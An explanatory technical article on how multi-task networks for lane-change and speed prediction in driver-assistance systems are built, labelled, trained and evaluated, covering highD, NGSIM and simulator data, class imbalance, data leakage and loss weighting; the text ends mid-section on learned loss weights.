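# Predicting lane changes and speeds for driver-assistance systems: how multi-task models are built, scored and checked for safety

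## What is predicted, and what the car does with it

A lane-change and speed prediction model, nowadays usually a neural network, takes in the recent positions and speeds of the vehicles on a stretch of road. It outputs a category (keep lane, change left or change right) and a number, such as a speed or the seconds left until a vehicle crosses the lane marking. Some models forecast what a nearby car will do, while others choose what the assisted car, which carries the system and which many papers call the "ego vehicle", should do next. Many papers call both tasks "lane-change prediction", so they are easy to confuse.

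### The assistance functions and the driver

Adaptive cruise control adjusts the car's speed to keep a pre-set distance from the vehicle in front, according to *Driver Assistance Technologies*, a guide for car buyers from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. *SwapTransformer* (Shamsoshoara, Salih and Aghazadeh, 2024), a paper by Volkswagen researchers, describes how this works in the company's Travel Assist package. The driver sets a speed, and the car slows behind slower traffic, then accelerates back to the set speed once the road is clear.

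Lane keeping is a looser term. NHTSA separates lane keeping assistance, which corrects the steering when the car is about to drift out of its lane, from lane centering assistance, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of the lane. The lane-keeping part of Travel Assist falls somewhere between the two, steering the car back to the centre if it drifts away and the driver has not signalled.

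Lane-change assist carries out the sideways move. In the version of Travel Assist that Shamsoshoara and colleagues describe, the driver switched on the indicator and the module checked the neighbouring lanes for other vehicles. If there was room, the car moved over gradually; if not, it stayed in its lane. The module accepts only three commands: keep the lane, go left or go right. Either the driver, using the indicator, or a neural network can supply the command.

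UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance systems (DCAS), which steer and control speed continuously while the driver supervises. It sorts assisted lane changes by who starts them. In a driver-initiated manoeuvre, the driver commands the lane change. In a driver-confirmed one, the system proposes it and the driver agrees. In a system-initiated one, the car begins by itself after giving the driver enough notice to react. The original 2024 text left the detailed requirements for system-initiated manoeuvres blank.

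For *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*, Mattas, Vass and colleagues (2025) drove six production cars along Interstate 24 near Nashville, where the UN rules do not apply, in the autumn of 2024. Five of the six changed lanes when the driver asked. One of the five also proposed lane changes for the driver to confirm, and another changed lanes with neither request nor confirmation. By September 2026, new Volkswagens could also change lanes without a request or confirmation, according to Carscoops' *Your New VW Can Change Lanes On Its Own Like A Tesla* (2026). Mercedes plans to introduce a highway system in the United States in spring 2027 that will overtake slower vehicles, merge and take exits on approved roads at up to 85 mph (137 km/h), according to DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*.

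The driver remains responsible when using any function that regulators class as driver assistance. NHTSA tells drivers, "You, as the driver, are responsible for driving the vehicle." UNECE keeps the responsibility with the driver even when the system starts the manoeuvre. It also concedes that drivers are likely to trust a system more, and supervise it less closely, the better it works. A driver who has stopped watching is a poor safeguard against a wrong prediction that leaves two or three seconds to react.

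### One lane change, four moments

*Early Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving Systems* (Mozaffari, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car stuck behind a slow vehicle while the assisted car approaches in the lane to its left. The paper calls the stuck car, whose behaviour the model forecasts, the target vehicle, and marks four moments in its lane change. First, its driver decides to overtake, which is not visible from outside. Then the car starts to drift towards the lane marking. Next, its centre crosses the marking, so half of the car is in the assisted car's lane. The lane change ends when the car has settled in the middle of the new lane. A move like this into the space ahead of the assisted car is a cut-in, and the assisted car should ease off as soon as the cut-in is imminent. To do so, it needs an estimate of the time to lane change, which is the time left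 until the target vehicle's centre crosses the marking.

How long a lane change takes depends on the road, the traffic and how it is timed. Mozaffari and colleagues give the usual figure of 3 to 5 seconds from the start of the drift to the end. Two large sets of recordings gave longer times, measured from the first sideways movement until the vehicle had settled. Lee, Olsen and Wierwille (2004), in *A Comprehensive Examination of Naturalistic Lane-Changes*, recorded 8,667 lane changes by 16 Virginia commuters, and the single lane changes averaged 6.28 seconds. Li, Yang and Pan (2021), in *In-depth Analysis of Durations of Discretionary Lane Changes on Freeway*, used drone footage of German motorways. Their 2,905 cars took 7.6 seconds on average to move left and 7.8 to move right, and heavy vehicles took more than 8. Individual cars took from under 4 seconds to over 21.

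UNECE defines the "lane change manoeuvre" more narrowly, as starting only when a front tyre reaches the lane marking and ending when the rear wheels have crossed it. The most assertive production system that Mattas and colleagues tested took around 5 seconds for the full movement, so 3 to 5 seconds is better treated as the fast end of the range than as typical.

Only the short part of a lane change before the car crosses the line is useful for a forecast. In the German data of Li and colleagues, cars moving right spent about half of the total time on it, a little under 4 seconds, and cars moving left spent less than half. Mozaffari and colleagues point out that a major group of earlier methods predicted a crossing at most 2.5 seconds ahead, after the drift had begun. Those methods detected lane changes more than they predicted them. To look further ahead, a model has to use the traffic around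 the target vehicle, such as a slow vehicle in front of it or a gap in the next lane.

Drivers use indicators too irregularly for them to be a reliable clue to a lane change. Mozaffari and colleagues cite older American and Chinese studies in which fewer than half of drivers signalled. The American work comes from the same Virginia team as the commuter recordings. Lee and colleagues examined 500 of their lane changes closely and found the indicator on in 44% of them (48% to the left, 35% to the right), with individual drivers ranging from 0 to 92%. Those trips date from 2000 and 2001, and the team deliberately picked a sample heavy in urgent and risky lane changes, so the figure does not describe ordinary driving today. *Exploring Turn Signal Usage Patterns in Lane Changes* (Jokhio, Olleja and colleagues, 2023) used newer Swedish data from around Gothenburg. It found that drivers signalled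 before starting in about 60% of cases, only after starting in 33%, and not at all in 7%, so the indicator gave no advance notice in about 40% of lane changes.

### From traffic data to probabilities

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers that describe the situation (the inputs) and produces numbers that describe the prediction (the outputs). Engineers train the network on recorded situations with known answers, called labels. A formula called the loss measures how far each output is from its label, and the training program makes small changes to the weights to reduce the loss.

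The input can be a list of each surrounding vehicle's speed, distance and lane. Mozaffari and colleagues instead used two seconds of simplified overhead images centred on the target vehicle. Each image is 200 by 80 pixels and covers 200 metres along the road and 20 metres across it, so a pixel represents one metre lengthwise but only 25 centimetres sideways. The finer sideways resolution magnifies the vehicle's drift towards the lane marking. Their network is a multi-task model because the same layers feed two outputs, one for the lane-change class and one for the time to lane change.

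To predict the class, the network first computes a raw score for each of keeping the lane, changing left and changing right. The standard softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all three. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%.

In one of the paper's examples, a truck has overtaken a slower truck and is about to return to the right-hand lane. The probabilities are for the next 5.2 seconds, the model's prediction horizon.

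| Time before the truck crossed the marking | Keep lane | Change right | Change left | Predicted time to lane change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 s | 50% | 48% | 2% | none given |
| 3.2 s | 15% | 85% | 0% | 3.05 s |
| 1.2 s | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.12 s |

The truck began to drift about 4 seconds before the crossing, so 5.2 seconds before it the network could use only the surrounding traffic, and its prediction was close to a coin toss. In another example, a car was closing in on a slow vehicle, and the network gave a left change a 97% probability 5.2 seconds before the crossing, before any sideways movement. The system also needs a threshold for acting on these probabilities. With a threshold of 40%, it would have reacted to the truck 5.2 seconds ahead, but with a threshold of 90% it would still have been waiting at 3.2 seconds. Choosing the threshold means trading missed lane changes against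 false alarms.

A network with enough weights can memorise its examples, so engineers divide the recordings into training, validation and test data. They use the training data to set the weights, and the validation data to make choices such as which version of the network to keep and when to stop training. They don't use the test data until those choices are final, so only the test data give a fair score. Mozaffari and colleagues had 60 recordings from highD, the German drone collection. They trained on the first 50 (7,487 driving scenarios), validated on the next 5 (932) and tested on the last 5 (698). Dividing by whole recordings prevents near-identical snapshots of the same vehicle, a fraction of a second apart, from landing in both the training and the test data.

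### A forecast of another car, or a command to one's own

The highD network predicts what another car will do, and its labels come from what that car did next. The assisted car can use the prediction to warn its driver or to slow down early, but the prediction alone does not control the car.

SwapTransformer, a Volkswagen network by Shamsoshoara and colleagues, predicts a lane-change class and a speed for the assisted car itself. Travel Assist acts on both, and the lane-change class replaces the driver's use of the indicator stalk. The training labels came from a program that drove by fixed rules in a simulator, and the network learned to reproduce its choices, an approach known as imitation learning.

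The two networks look much alike on paper. Both take in the positions and lanes of the vehicles over the last few seconds, and both train with a cross-entropy loss for the category and a mean squared error for the number. A researcher could in principle use the same input file for both and change only the column of labels. The term "ego vehicle lane change prediction" adds to the confusion because it often means predicting what the human driver is about to do from head position and gaze, in a system that sends no commands to the car.

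A lane-change forecast can be checked against the recording, which shows whether the target vehicle crossed the marking within the prediction horizon. If the model misses a lane change that is a second or two away, the assisted car may brake late. A false alarm makes the car slow down unnecessarily. Mozaffari and colleagues treat this as more a loss of comfort than a danger, but hard braking may endanger the driver behind.

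A command is scored as an error when it differs from what the recorded driver did, but the recorded driver was not necessarily right. If the program in the recording waited two seconds before moving left and the network moves at once, the score counts those two seconds as wrong. On the road, the early move might be just as good, or it might put the assisted car in front of a faster one, and comparing it with the recording cannot show which. The early move also changes what happens next, because the car is now in another lane, in a situation the recording does not contain.

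The effect of a speed error also depends on whether the speed is a forecast or a command. If a forecast puts a target vehicle's speed 2 metres per second too high, the gap behind that vehicle will be 6 metres shorter after three seconds than the assisted car planned for. If a command is 2 metres per second too high, the assisted car drives about 7 km/h faster than the recorded driver chose to. On an empty road, that may only mean breaking the speed limit. Behind another vehicle, adaptive cruise control may well keep the distance anyway.

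A car that acts on its own commands still needs forecasts of other vehicles. UNECE forbids a system to start a manoeuvre when it detects a risk of collision with another road user in the car's predicted path, and the system can't judge that risk without predicting where other road users will be. Lane-change assist is supposed to block unsafe commands at this point, but it does not always leave other vehicles much room. Mattas and colleagues examined the safety margins of three production cars as they changed lanes, at the driver's request, in front of another instrumented car. All three made the car behind slow down, and in one case the gap was small enough to be rated a hard challenge in a simulation of an attentive driver.

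## Choosing the driving data and labelling the lane changes

Researchers get the labels from recorded driving, and their choice of recordings limits what the network can learn. Their labelling rules also affect how hard the task is, so a "three-second prediction" in one paper can be quite different from one in another.

### Drone footage, rooftop cameras and a simulator

*The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes the German drone collection introduced in the previous section. The researchers flew a camera drone beside motorways around Cologne in 2017 and 2018 and made 60 recordings at six sites. The recordings total 16.5 hours, and each shows about 420 metres of road. Software found the vehicles in every frame, 25 times a second, and joined the detections into tracks for about 110,500 vehicles. The average position error is below 3 centimetres. Drivers hardly notice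 the drone because of its height, so they drive as they normally would.

The highD team flew its drone only in sunny, windless weather between 8 am and 5 pm, so the dataset contains no rain or night driving. It also contains little slow traffic. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) searched highD for scenes to test automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h and found mainly faster driving. Each recording covers only 420 metres of road, which a car at 120 km/h crosses in 12.6 seconds. The median vehicle stays in view for 13.6 seconds, and only 5,600 of the more than 11,000 lane changes are in view from beginning to end.

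NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation) is an older American dataset. In 2005, researchers working for the US Department of Transportation filmed two Californian motorways from tall buildings, for 45 minutes each. Traffic was dense, and Krajewski and colleagues found that none of the 9,206 vehicles averaged more than 75 km/h, although the limit was 105 km/h. Vehicles also changed lanes over four times as often as in highD, on roads with five or six lanes in each direction. NGSIM therefore includes the slow lane changes in dense traffic that highD lacks.

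NGSIM's measurements are much worse, however. Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008) found in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* that about 10% of the recorded accelerations exceeded 3 metres per second squared, whether speeding up or slowing down. If the data were accurate, drivers would have been using the pedals only occasionally, but hard, to jump between a few preferred speeds.

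Part of the trouble is that the speeds and accelerations are calculated from differences between successive positions, which magnifies position errors. If these errors are independent, with a typical size of σ, and the positions are 0.1 seconds apart, the formulas of Thiemann and colleagues give a speed error of σ / (0.1 × √2) and an acceleration error of √6 × σ / 0.1². A position error of one centimetre then produces a speed error of 7 centimetres per second and an acceleration error of 2.4 metres per second squared, which is as large as the deceleration in fairly firm braking.

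Thiemann and colleagues smoothed the data by averaging each value with those before and after it. Smoothing the positions too strongly makes lane changes look longer than they were. Averaging in both directions also mixes later measurements into each value, so a network trained on such values gets a little information about the future that a car on the road would not have. The same problem applies to highD, because Krajewski and colleagues used all of a vehicle's detections to smooth its track, though the effect is probably weaker there since the raw positions were already good.

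Smoothing cannot repair every error. In NGSIM, the tracking software sometimes put two cars driving side by side into the same lane, which looks like a collision. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection* (2022) overlaid the data on the original video and found a vehicle that was given another vehicle's number just after it moved from lane 5 to lane 4. Such an error is especially harmful for lane-change prediction because it breaks the track at the event the network has to learn. The same team has published a reconstructed version of the data.

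The third dataset, OSHA (Overtaking on Simulated HighwAys), was used to train Volkswagen's SwapTransformer. Shamsoshoara and colleagues produced it by having a program drive the assisted car through 900 episodes in the company's simulator. It contains nearly 9 million samples, recorded at 50 a second, which is about 50 hours of driving. The simulator also recorded up to 20 vehicles within 100 metres.

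| | highD | NGSIM (motorways) | OSHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | drone | cameras on buildings | simulator |
| Hours recorded | 16.5 | 1.5 | about 50 |
| Typical speeds | peaks at 80 and 120 km/h | averages below 75 km/h | 0 to 80 km/h |
| Lane changes | over 11,000 | 0.45 per vehicle | 5,147 commands |
| Moment of the driver's decision | not visible | not visible | recorded |

The last row shows OSHA's main advantage. The simulator logs each lane-change command, so a researcher knows to within a fiftieth of a second when the program decided to change lanes, whereas drone footage shows only the car's movement. The speeds are a weakness, because the simulator's limits run from 30 to 80 km/h and a German car at its usual 120 km/h is outside the data's range.

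### How much history, and how far ahead

Researchers cut each track into samples. Each sample has an observation window, the stretch of history the network receives, and a label for what happened afterwards.

A longer observation window gives the network more input but takes up more of each vehicle's recorded track, so fewer lane changes can be used. De Cristofaro, Hofbaur and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers*, tried twelve combinations of window and prediction horizon on highD. They kept a lane change only if the vehicle had been in view for at least the length of the window plus the horizon. This left 9,517 lane changes with a one-second window and a three-second horizon, but only 3,835 with a three-second window and a six-second horizon.

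The lost lane changes come disproportionately from faster cars. A car at 120 km/h travels 300 metres in nine seconds, so only its lane changes in the last 120 metres of the picture count. A car travelling faster than 168 km/h leaves the picture in under nine seconds, so its lane changes never count. The longer windows brought little benefit, since the best network's accuracy at the three-second horizon changed by only half a percentage point between a one-second and a three-second window.

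The horizon has a far larger effect. With a two-second window, the same type of network was right 96.7% of the time for a three-second horizon and 83.9% for a six-second one. Most of that drop probably comes from the mix of examples. De Cristofaro and colleagues placed each sample at a random time before the crossing, up to the full horizon. Two thirds of the lane-change samples for a three-second horizon fall in the last two seconds, when the car is usually drifting already, compared with one third for a six-second horizon. In every setting, the network began to miss lane changes once the crossing was more than two to three seconds away.

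### "Within three seconds" or "in exactly three seconds"

Suppose a car's centre crosses the left lane marking at second 10 of a recording. An interval rule with a three-second horizon labels every sample from second 7 to second 10 "change left". *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) uses a rule of this kind, with horizons from one to six seconds. Under a fixed-instant rule, only the sample at second 7 counts as a three-second prediction. *DNC-IMM* (Byun and Kong, 2026) uses this kind of rule and tests its method at exactly one, two and three seconds before the crossing.

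The fixed-instant test at three seconds is harder because every lane-change sample comes three seconds before the lane change. Under the interval rule, evenly spread samples come only 1.5 seconds before it on average. Scores from the two tests are therefore not comparable, even if both papers report a three-second horizon.

The interval rule suits a working system better because the assisted car doesn't know how far away the next crossing is, so its network has to run continuously and give a sensible answer at any moment. De Cristofaro and colleagues point out that a network trained at one set instant may fail to recognise the same lane change earlier or later. However, the interval rule changes the label abruptly at the interval's edge. In the example, the sample at second 6.9 is labelled "keep lane" and the one at second 7.0 is labelled "change left", although the two scenes are practically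 identical. Some errors at that edge are unavoidable and are weak evidence of the network's quality.

### When a lane change begins

De Cristofaro and colleagues count up to the moment when highD assigns the vehicle to a new lane, which is when its centre crosses the marking. Mozaffari and colleagues also use this crossing, which is easy to find in the data but comes late. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of camera datasets, discusses a similar rule that uses the centre of the car's rear end. By the time that point crosses the marking, the lane change is nearly half finished.

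*Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sets the start of a lane change earlier, when the vehicle is at least 0.2 metres from the middle of its lane and then keeps moving the same way for at least half a second. The lane change ends when the vehicle is entirely in the new lane and has not moved back for a second. A 0.2-metre threshold is workable on highD, where errors are a few centimetres, but it would be much less reliable on raw NGSIM data, where the software sometimes gets the lane wrong.

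Timing the forecast from the start of the drift instead of the lane crossing can more than double how far ahead the network has to look. In the data of Li and colleagues, cars moving right drift for a little under four seconds before crossing. A forecast made three seconds before the crossing can therefore use about a second of drift. A forecast made three seconds before the drift begins comes almost seven seconds before the crossing and can use only the surrounding traffic.

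Both kinds of rule also label a sample by what happened afterwards. A driver who drifts towards the marking, notices a car alongside and pulls back has not completed a lane change, so the sample is labelled "keep lane". If the car alongside is the assisted car, it would have been right to slow down, but the test counts that as a false alarm.

The highD coordinates run the same way across the whole picture, but traffic runs both ways, so De Cristofaro and colleagues reverse the signs for one carriageway. Otherwise, a move to the driver's left would look like a move to the right for half of the vehicles.

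### Why "keep lane" is almost always right

Drivers spend most of their time in their lane. In OSHA's raw data, the program gave 5,147 lane-change commands in 8,970,692 samples, or one in about 1,740. A model that always predicts "keep lane" would therefore be 99.94% accurate on this data without ever predicting a lane change.

The class imbalance is less extreme in recordings of real traffic because a forecast label covers several seconds rather than one instant. Krajewski and colleagues report 447 hours of total driving time in highD. With 11,000 lane changes and a three-second interval before each, at most about 2% of that time carries a lane-change label, so a model that always predicts "keep lane" would still be about 98% accurate. In *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) reached 99.1% accuracy on highD at three seconds, but only 87.6%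 on a score that weights the three classes equally.

The imbalance harms training as well as scoring. Training reduces the average loss over all samples, and when nearly all of them are "keep lane", the model can lower that average fastest by predicting "keep lane" with high confidence. Researchers have several remedies, but each has drawbacks.

**Undersampling** means throwing away "keep lane" samples until the classes are of similar size. Mozaffari and colleagues cut that class to the average size of the left and right classes, while De Cristofaro and colleagues cut it to their combined size. Undersampling is simple but discards most of the data on ordinary driving. It also doesn't add any of the hardest "keep lane" cases, in which a vehicle changes lanes just after the horizon ends. Mozaffari and colleagues wanted more of these cases but could not find enough because the 420-metre stretch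 is too short.

Undersampling also distorts the predicted probabilities. Suppose half of the training samples are lane changes, and the network gives a vehicle an 80% probability of changing lanes, or odds of 4 to 1. On the road, only about 2% of moments precede a lane change, so the odds before considering anything about the vehicle are 1 to 49, rather than the 1 to 1 in the training data. The corrected odds are 4 to 49, which is a probability of about 8%. A system that brakes when the uncorrected probability reaches 80% would brake mostly for cars that stay in their lane. Kılınç and colleagues, who also train on a balanced selection, adjust the probabilities afterwards using held-out data.

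**Weighted losses** keep all the samples but make errors on rare classes count for more. The cross-entropy loss for a sample is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true class, and a weighted version multiplies it by a number for that class. If the weights are inversely proportional to the class sizes, a lane-change command in raw OSHA data counts about 1,740 times as much as a "keep lane" sample. A sample wrongly labelled as a lane change gets the same large weight, so heavy weights are risky on data as noisy as NGSIM. Weighting shifts the predicted probabilities in the same way as undersampling. Shi, Xie and colleagues use a related method called focal loss, which reduces the penalty for examples the network already classifies correctly with high confidence.

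Another approach changes the decision rule instead of the training. The rule assigns a penalty to each kind of error and picks the answer with the lowest expected penalty. If missing a lane change is penalised ten times as heavily as a false alarm, the rule predicts a lane change whenever its probability is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. This leaves the probabilities unchanged and makes the preference for caution explicit, so an engineer can adjust it. But the rule only works as intended if the probabilities are well calibrated. Balanced training already makes the lane-change probabilities too high, so applying the rule afterwards favours lane changes a second time.

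**Copying and relabelling** is Volkswagen's approach. The controller needs about 20 samples, or 0.4 seconds, to process a command and start the manoeuvre, so Shamsoshoara and colleagues also labelled those samples as lane-change commands. They added a fourth class, "Transition", for when the car is moving between lanes.

| Class | Raw samples | Share | Processed samples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
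| Keep lane | 8,965,545 | 99.94% | 6,669,208 | 81.27% |
| Change left | 2,648 | 0.03% | 35,859 | 0.44% |
| Change right | 2,499 | 0.03% | 33,260 | 0.41% |
| Transition | 0 | 0% | 1,468,115 | 17.89% |
| All | 8,970,692 | | 8,206,442 | |

The always-"keep lane" model now scores 81%, but most of the apparent improvement comes from the Transition class, which is probably easy to recognise because the network's inputs include the assisted car's lane-change status. A model that recognised every transition and otherwise answered "keep lane" would be 99.16% accurate without ever starting a lane change. The 69,119 commands are copies of about 5,000 decisions, each copy in nearly the same traffic as the one before it, so they add lane-change samples but hardly any new situations.

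The number of lane changes per episode is uncertain. Shamsoshoara and colleagues report about 20 in an episode of 20,000 steps, but their table lists 10,000 samples per episode, and its totals imply an average of fewer than six lane changes in each.

### Labels from a program

The program that drove the assisted car in OSHA changed lanes only when four conditions held:

- The distances and times to collision, in the current lane and the new one, were above set limits.
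- The car could drive faster after the change, or just as fast in a free lane to the right.
- A neighbouring lane existed and had no vehicle alongside.
- The Travel Assist controller accepted the command.

Labels made this way are consistent, easy to produce and exactly timed, whereas human drivers differ from each other and from one day to the next. But a network that reproduces these labels perfectly has learned four rules and their thresholds rather than how people drive. If the program's safe distance is too long or too short, the network learns that error too, and testing it against the same labels won't reveal the problem.

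The program also used data on at most six vehicles, those in front and behind in its own lane and the two next to it. The network receives data on up to 20, but up to 14 of those had no direct influence on the program's choices, so the network can learn little from the labels about how to use them. A human driver who sees brake lights three cars ahead might stay in the lane, but OSHA has no examples of that kind of foresight. Shamsoshoara and colleagues plan to replace the program with human drivers.

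They also trimmed episodes in which the assisted car collided with another vehicle, for instance after the other vehicle suddenly changed lanes. Processing removed 764,250 samples in total. About 112,500 of these came from cutting the last 2.5 seconds of all 900 episodes, because the labels there would lie beyond the end of the episode. The other 650,000 or so, about 3.6 hours of driving, seem to have been removed mostly because of collisions.

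Trimming is reasonable because a network shouldn't imitate decisions that ended in a crash. But it leaves few examples of the seconds when a collision is becoming likely, so the network has little chance to learn what to do in them. And because the remaining drives nearly always end well, the processed data can't be used to estimate how often the program's rules lead to a crash.

### Splitting by recording

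Mozaffari and colleagues divided the data by whole recordings. Shuffling all the samples and splitting them at random instead produces scores that are too good.

In highD, a two-second window contains 50 frames and shares 49 of them with the window that starts one frame later. In general, two windows of length L that start s frames apart share (L − s) / L of their content, according to *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026). For OSHA's five-second history at 50 samples a second, neighbouring windows share 249 of 250 samples. If we randomly assign 80% of the windows to training and 20% to testing, the chance that both neighbours of a test window are also in the test data is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of test windows have at least one almost identical neighbour in the training data, usually with the same label. Because of this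 overlap, called data leakage, a network can do well on those test windows by remembering their neighbours.

The study that gives the formula measured the effect on sensor data unrelated to driving. When it started a new window every 100 samples instead of every 2, precision under random splitting fell by a median of 0.256 on a scale from 0 to 1, though part of the fall came from having less training data. For car cameras, *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) reports that deliberately leaking images into a clean split raised the scores by more than 12% at each of two steps. Such leakage is easy to cause by accident. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), an engineer describes pooling the images from all the vehicles and splitting them 70/30 at random.

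*A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026) keeps all of a vehicle's windows together, so near-identical windows don't end up in both the training and test data. The two sets can still share scenes, because a car in the test data may be following one in the training data, and each appears in the other's list of surrounding vehicles. *Toward Unified Practices in Trajectory Prediction Research on Bird's-Eye-View Datasets* (2024) proposes cutting each recording into ten time spans, assigning each span to training, validation or testing, and allowing no vehicle in more than one of the three. Splitting by whole recordings is simpler and stricter. Byun and Kong did this with highD, using 43 recordings for training, 5 for validation and 12 for testing.

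De Cristofaro and colleagues split their samples at random. They took at most one "keep lane" sample from each track, which avoids the worst of the duplication, but vehicles from the same minute of a recording can still end up on both sides of the split. Their accuracies may therefore be somewhat too high, and the paper gives no way to tell by how much.

Even a split by recording leaves the same six stretches of motorway in both the training and the test data. Shi, Xie and colleagues tested on two highD sites that the network had never seen, but they took 20% of the samples from the training sites as validation data. If they drew them at random, near-identical samples will appear in both the training and the validation data. The final test stays clean, but the choice between versions of the network may favour one that memorises. Holding out whole sites also leaves less data for training,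 which is a problem when there are few sites. It takes away two of highD's six, and NGSIM has only two motorway sites altogether.

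## Training one network with two losses

In a multi-task model, shared layers turn the input into intermediate numbers called features. Two smaller networks, called heads, each use those features to produce one of the two outputs. Training can only reduce one number, so engineers have to combine the errors of both heads into a single loss. If they combine them poorly, the shared network can perform worse than two separate networks.

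### From the input to two outputs

The features depend on what the input contains. Xu, Lin and Liu (2022), in *A deep learning approach for vehicle velocity prediction*, measured how much data on surrounding vehicles improves speed prediction. They used the highD dataset and a transformer, a type of network that learns which parts of its input to combine. With only the car's own position and acceleration as input, the mean squared error of the predicted speed was 0.0612. Adding the vehicle in front lowered it to 0.0539, and also adding the vehicles ahead in the neighbouring lanes lowered it to 0.0500, 18% below the error with the car's own data alone.

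The relative gain is informative, but the forecast is little use to a car because it reaches only one video frame (0.04 seconds) ahead. If the errors are in metres per second, 0.05 corresponds to a typical error of 0.22 m/s. A car accelerating at 1 m/s² changes its speed by only 0.04 m/s in 0.04 seconds, so repeating the current speed would probably have been more accurate.

The network of Mozaffari and colleagues shows the usual path from input to output:

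1. The network takes in its ten overhead images, each 200 by 80 pixels, as one stack.
2. Three rounds of filtering follow. In each round, 16 small filters slide over the images and respond to local patterns, and the network then keeps only the largest value in each block of 2 by 2. This is a convolutional neural network (CNN). It leaves a grid of 25 by 10 cells with 16 numbers in each, or 4,000 features.
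3. An attention step divides the grid into four areas: front left, front right, back left and back right of the target vehicle. It gives each area a weight, with the four weights adding up to one, and multiplies the area's features by that weight.
4. The class head passes the result through 128 intermediate units to three scores, which softmax turns into probabilities. The time head passes the same result through 512 units to one number, the time to lane change, and replaces any negative value with zero.

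The two heads share only the filters and the attention step. The filters contain about 6,000 weights, and the heads contain about 2.5 million if each takes in all 4,000 features. Training adjusts the same 48 filters to reduce both losses, so a filter that helps one task can last only if the other task's loss doesn't move its weights too far in another direction.

### The two losses

Suppose there are n training samples. For sample i, pᵢ is the probability that the network gave to the true class, vᵢ is the true speed and uᵢ is the predicted speed. The cross-entropy loss, the mean squared error and the weighted total are:

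class loss = −(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ

speed loss = (1/n) × Σ (vᵢ − uᵢ)²

total loss = class loss + γ × speed loss

Σ means the sum over all samples, log is the natural logarithm, and γ (gamma) is the loss weight. Mozaffari and colleagues train with this total loss but replace the speed with the time to lane change. SwapTransformer adds four losses, which the next section describes.

Both losses come from choosing the weights that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. This probability is called the likelihood. For many samples it is a product of many small numbers, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Minimising the negative of that sum, the negative log-likelihood, is the same as maximising the likelihood.

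For the class, the likelihood of a sample is simply pᵢ, and the cross-entropy loss is the average negative log-likelihood without any further assumption. For the speed, the network gives one number rather than probabilities, so an assumption has to fill the gap. The usual one is that true speeds scatter around the prediction in a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a fixed spread σ. The likelihood of a true speed v is then

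exp(−(v − u)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

and minus its logarithm is

(v − u)² / 2σ² + log σ + a constant.

With σ fixed, only the squared error can change, so minimising the mean squared error means assuming that errors follow a bell curve with the same spread in every situation. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017) used this to explain the loss weight in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*. Adding the two negative log-likelihoods gives the total loss above, with γ = 1 / 2σ², so a quantity that the network can't predict closely should get a small weight.

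### Why the units matter

Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.7 and gets the speed wrong by 3 m/s. The class loss is −log 0.7, or 0.36, and the speed loss is 3², or 9. With γ set to 1, the speed loss makes up 96% of the total, so a slightly better speed prediction can reduce the total far more than a better class prediction. Changing the unit to kilometres per hour turns the same speed error into 10.8 and raises its loss to 117.

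The usual fix is to standardise the speeds by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation in the training data is 8 m/s, a 3 m/s error becomes 3/8 and its squared loss falls to 0.14, which makes the class loss the larger of the two.

Standardising is itself a choice of weight, so a paper that reports "equal weights" after rescaling has still weighted the tasks. Some researchers instead rescale each quantity so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. If the speeds run from 10 to 40 m/s, the same 3 m/s error becomes 0.1 and its loss 0.01, which is 14 times smaller than with standardising.

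The size of a loss is also an imperfect guide to its influence, because training follows the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if an output changed slightly. In the standardised example, the class loss is about 2.5 times as large as the speed loss. But the gradient on the speed output is 2 × 3/8, or 0.75, while the gradient on the true class's score is 0.3 (one minus the probability of 0.7). The speed task's gradient is therefore 2.5 times as large, even though its loss is smaller.

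A task's share of the total loss can differ widely from its share of the gradients in the shared layers. In the drug-screening model in *D2ML* (2026), one of three tasks made up 82.2% of the total loss but only 14.5% of the summed gradient sizes in those layers. Weighting each task by the inverse of its loss cut that task's share of the loss to 33.8%. But measured by gradients, the task already had less than an equal share of the influence, and the new weights reduced it further.

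### Fixed, scheduled and learned weights

**Fixed weights** are the simplest method. Engineers try several values of γ and keep the one that does best on the validation data. Each trial retrains the whole network, which Kendall and colleagues say often takes days for large image models. The best value also changes with the units, the data and the prediction horizon.

**Scheduled weights** change during training according to a plan. Mozaffari and colleagues start with the class alone and gradually add the time. *Behavior-Grounded Lane Representation Learning for Multi-Task Traffic Digital Twins* (2026), which deals with roadside camera data, describes a three-phase plan in which the network first learns what role each lane plays, then learns to match lanes between cameras, and finally trains mostly on the matching. This is meant to keep the two objectives from conflicting early on, when the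 features are still unformed. The schedule gives engineers more settings to choose.

**Learned weights** leave the choice to the training program. Kendall and colleagues treat the spreads as two more adjustable numbers and minimise

speed loss / 2σ₁² + class loss / σ₂² + log σ₁ + log σ₂.

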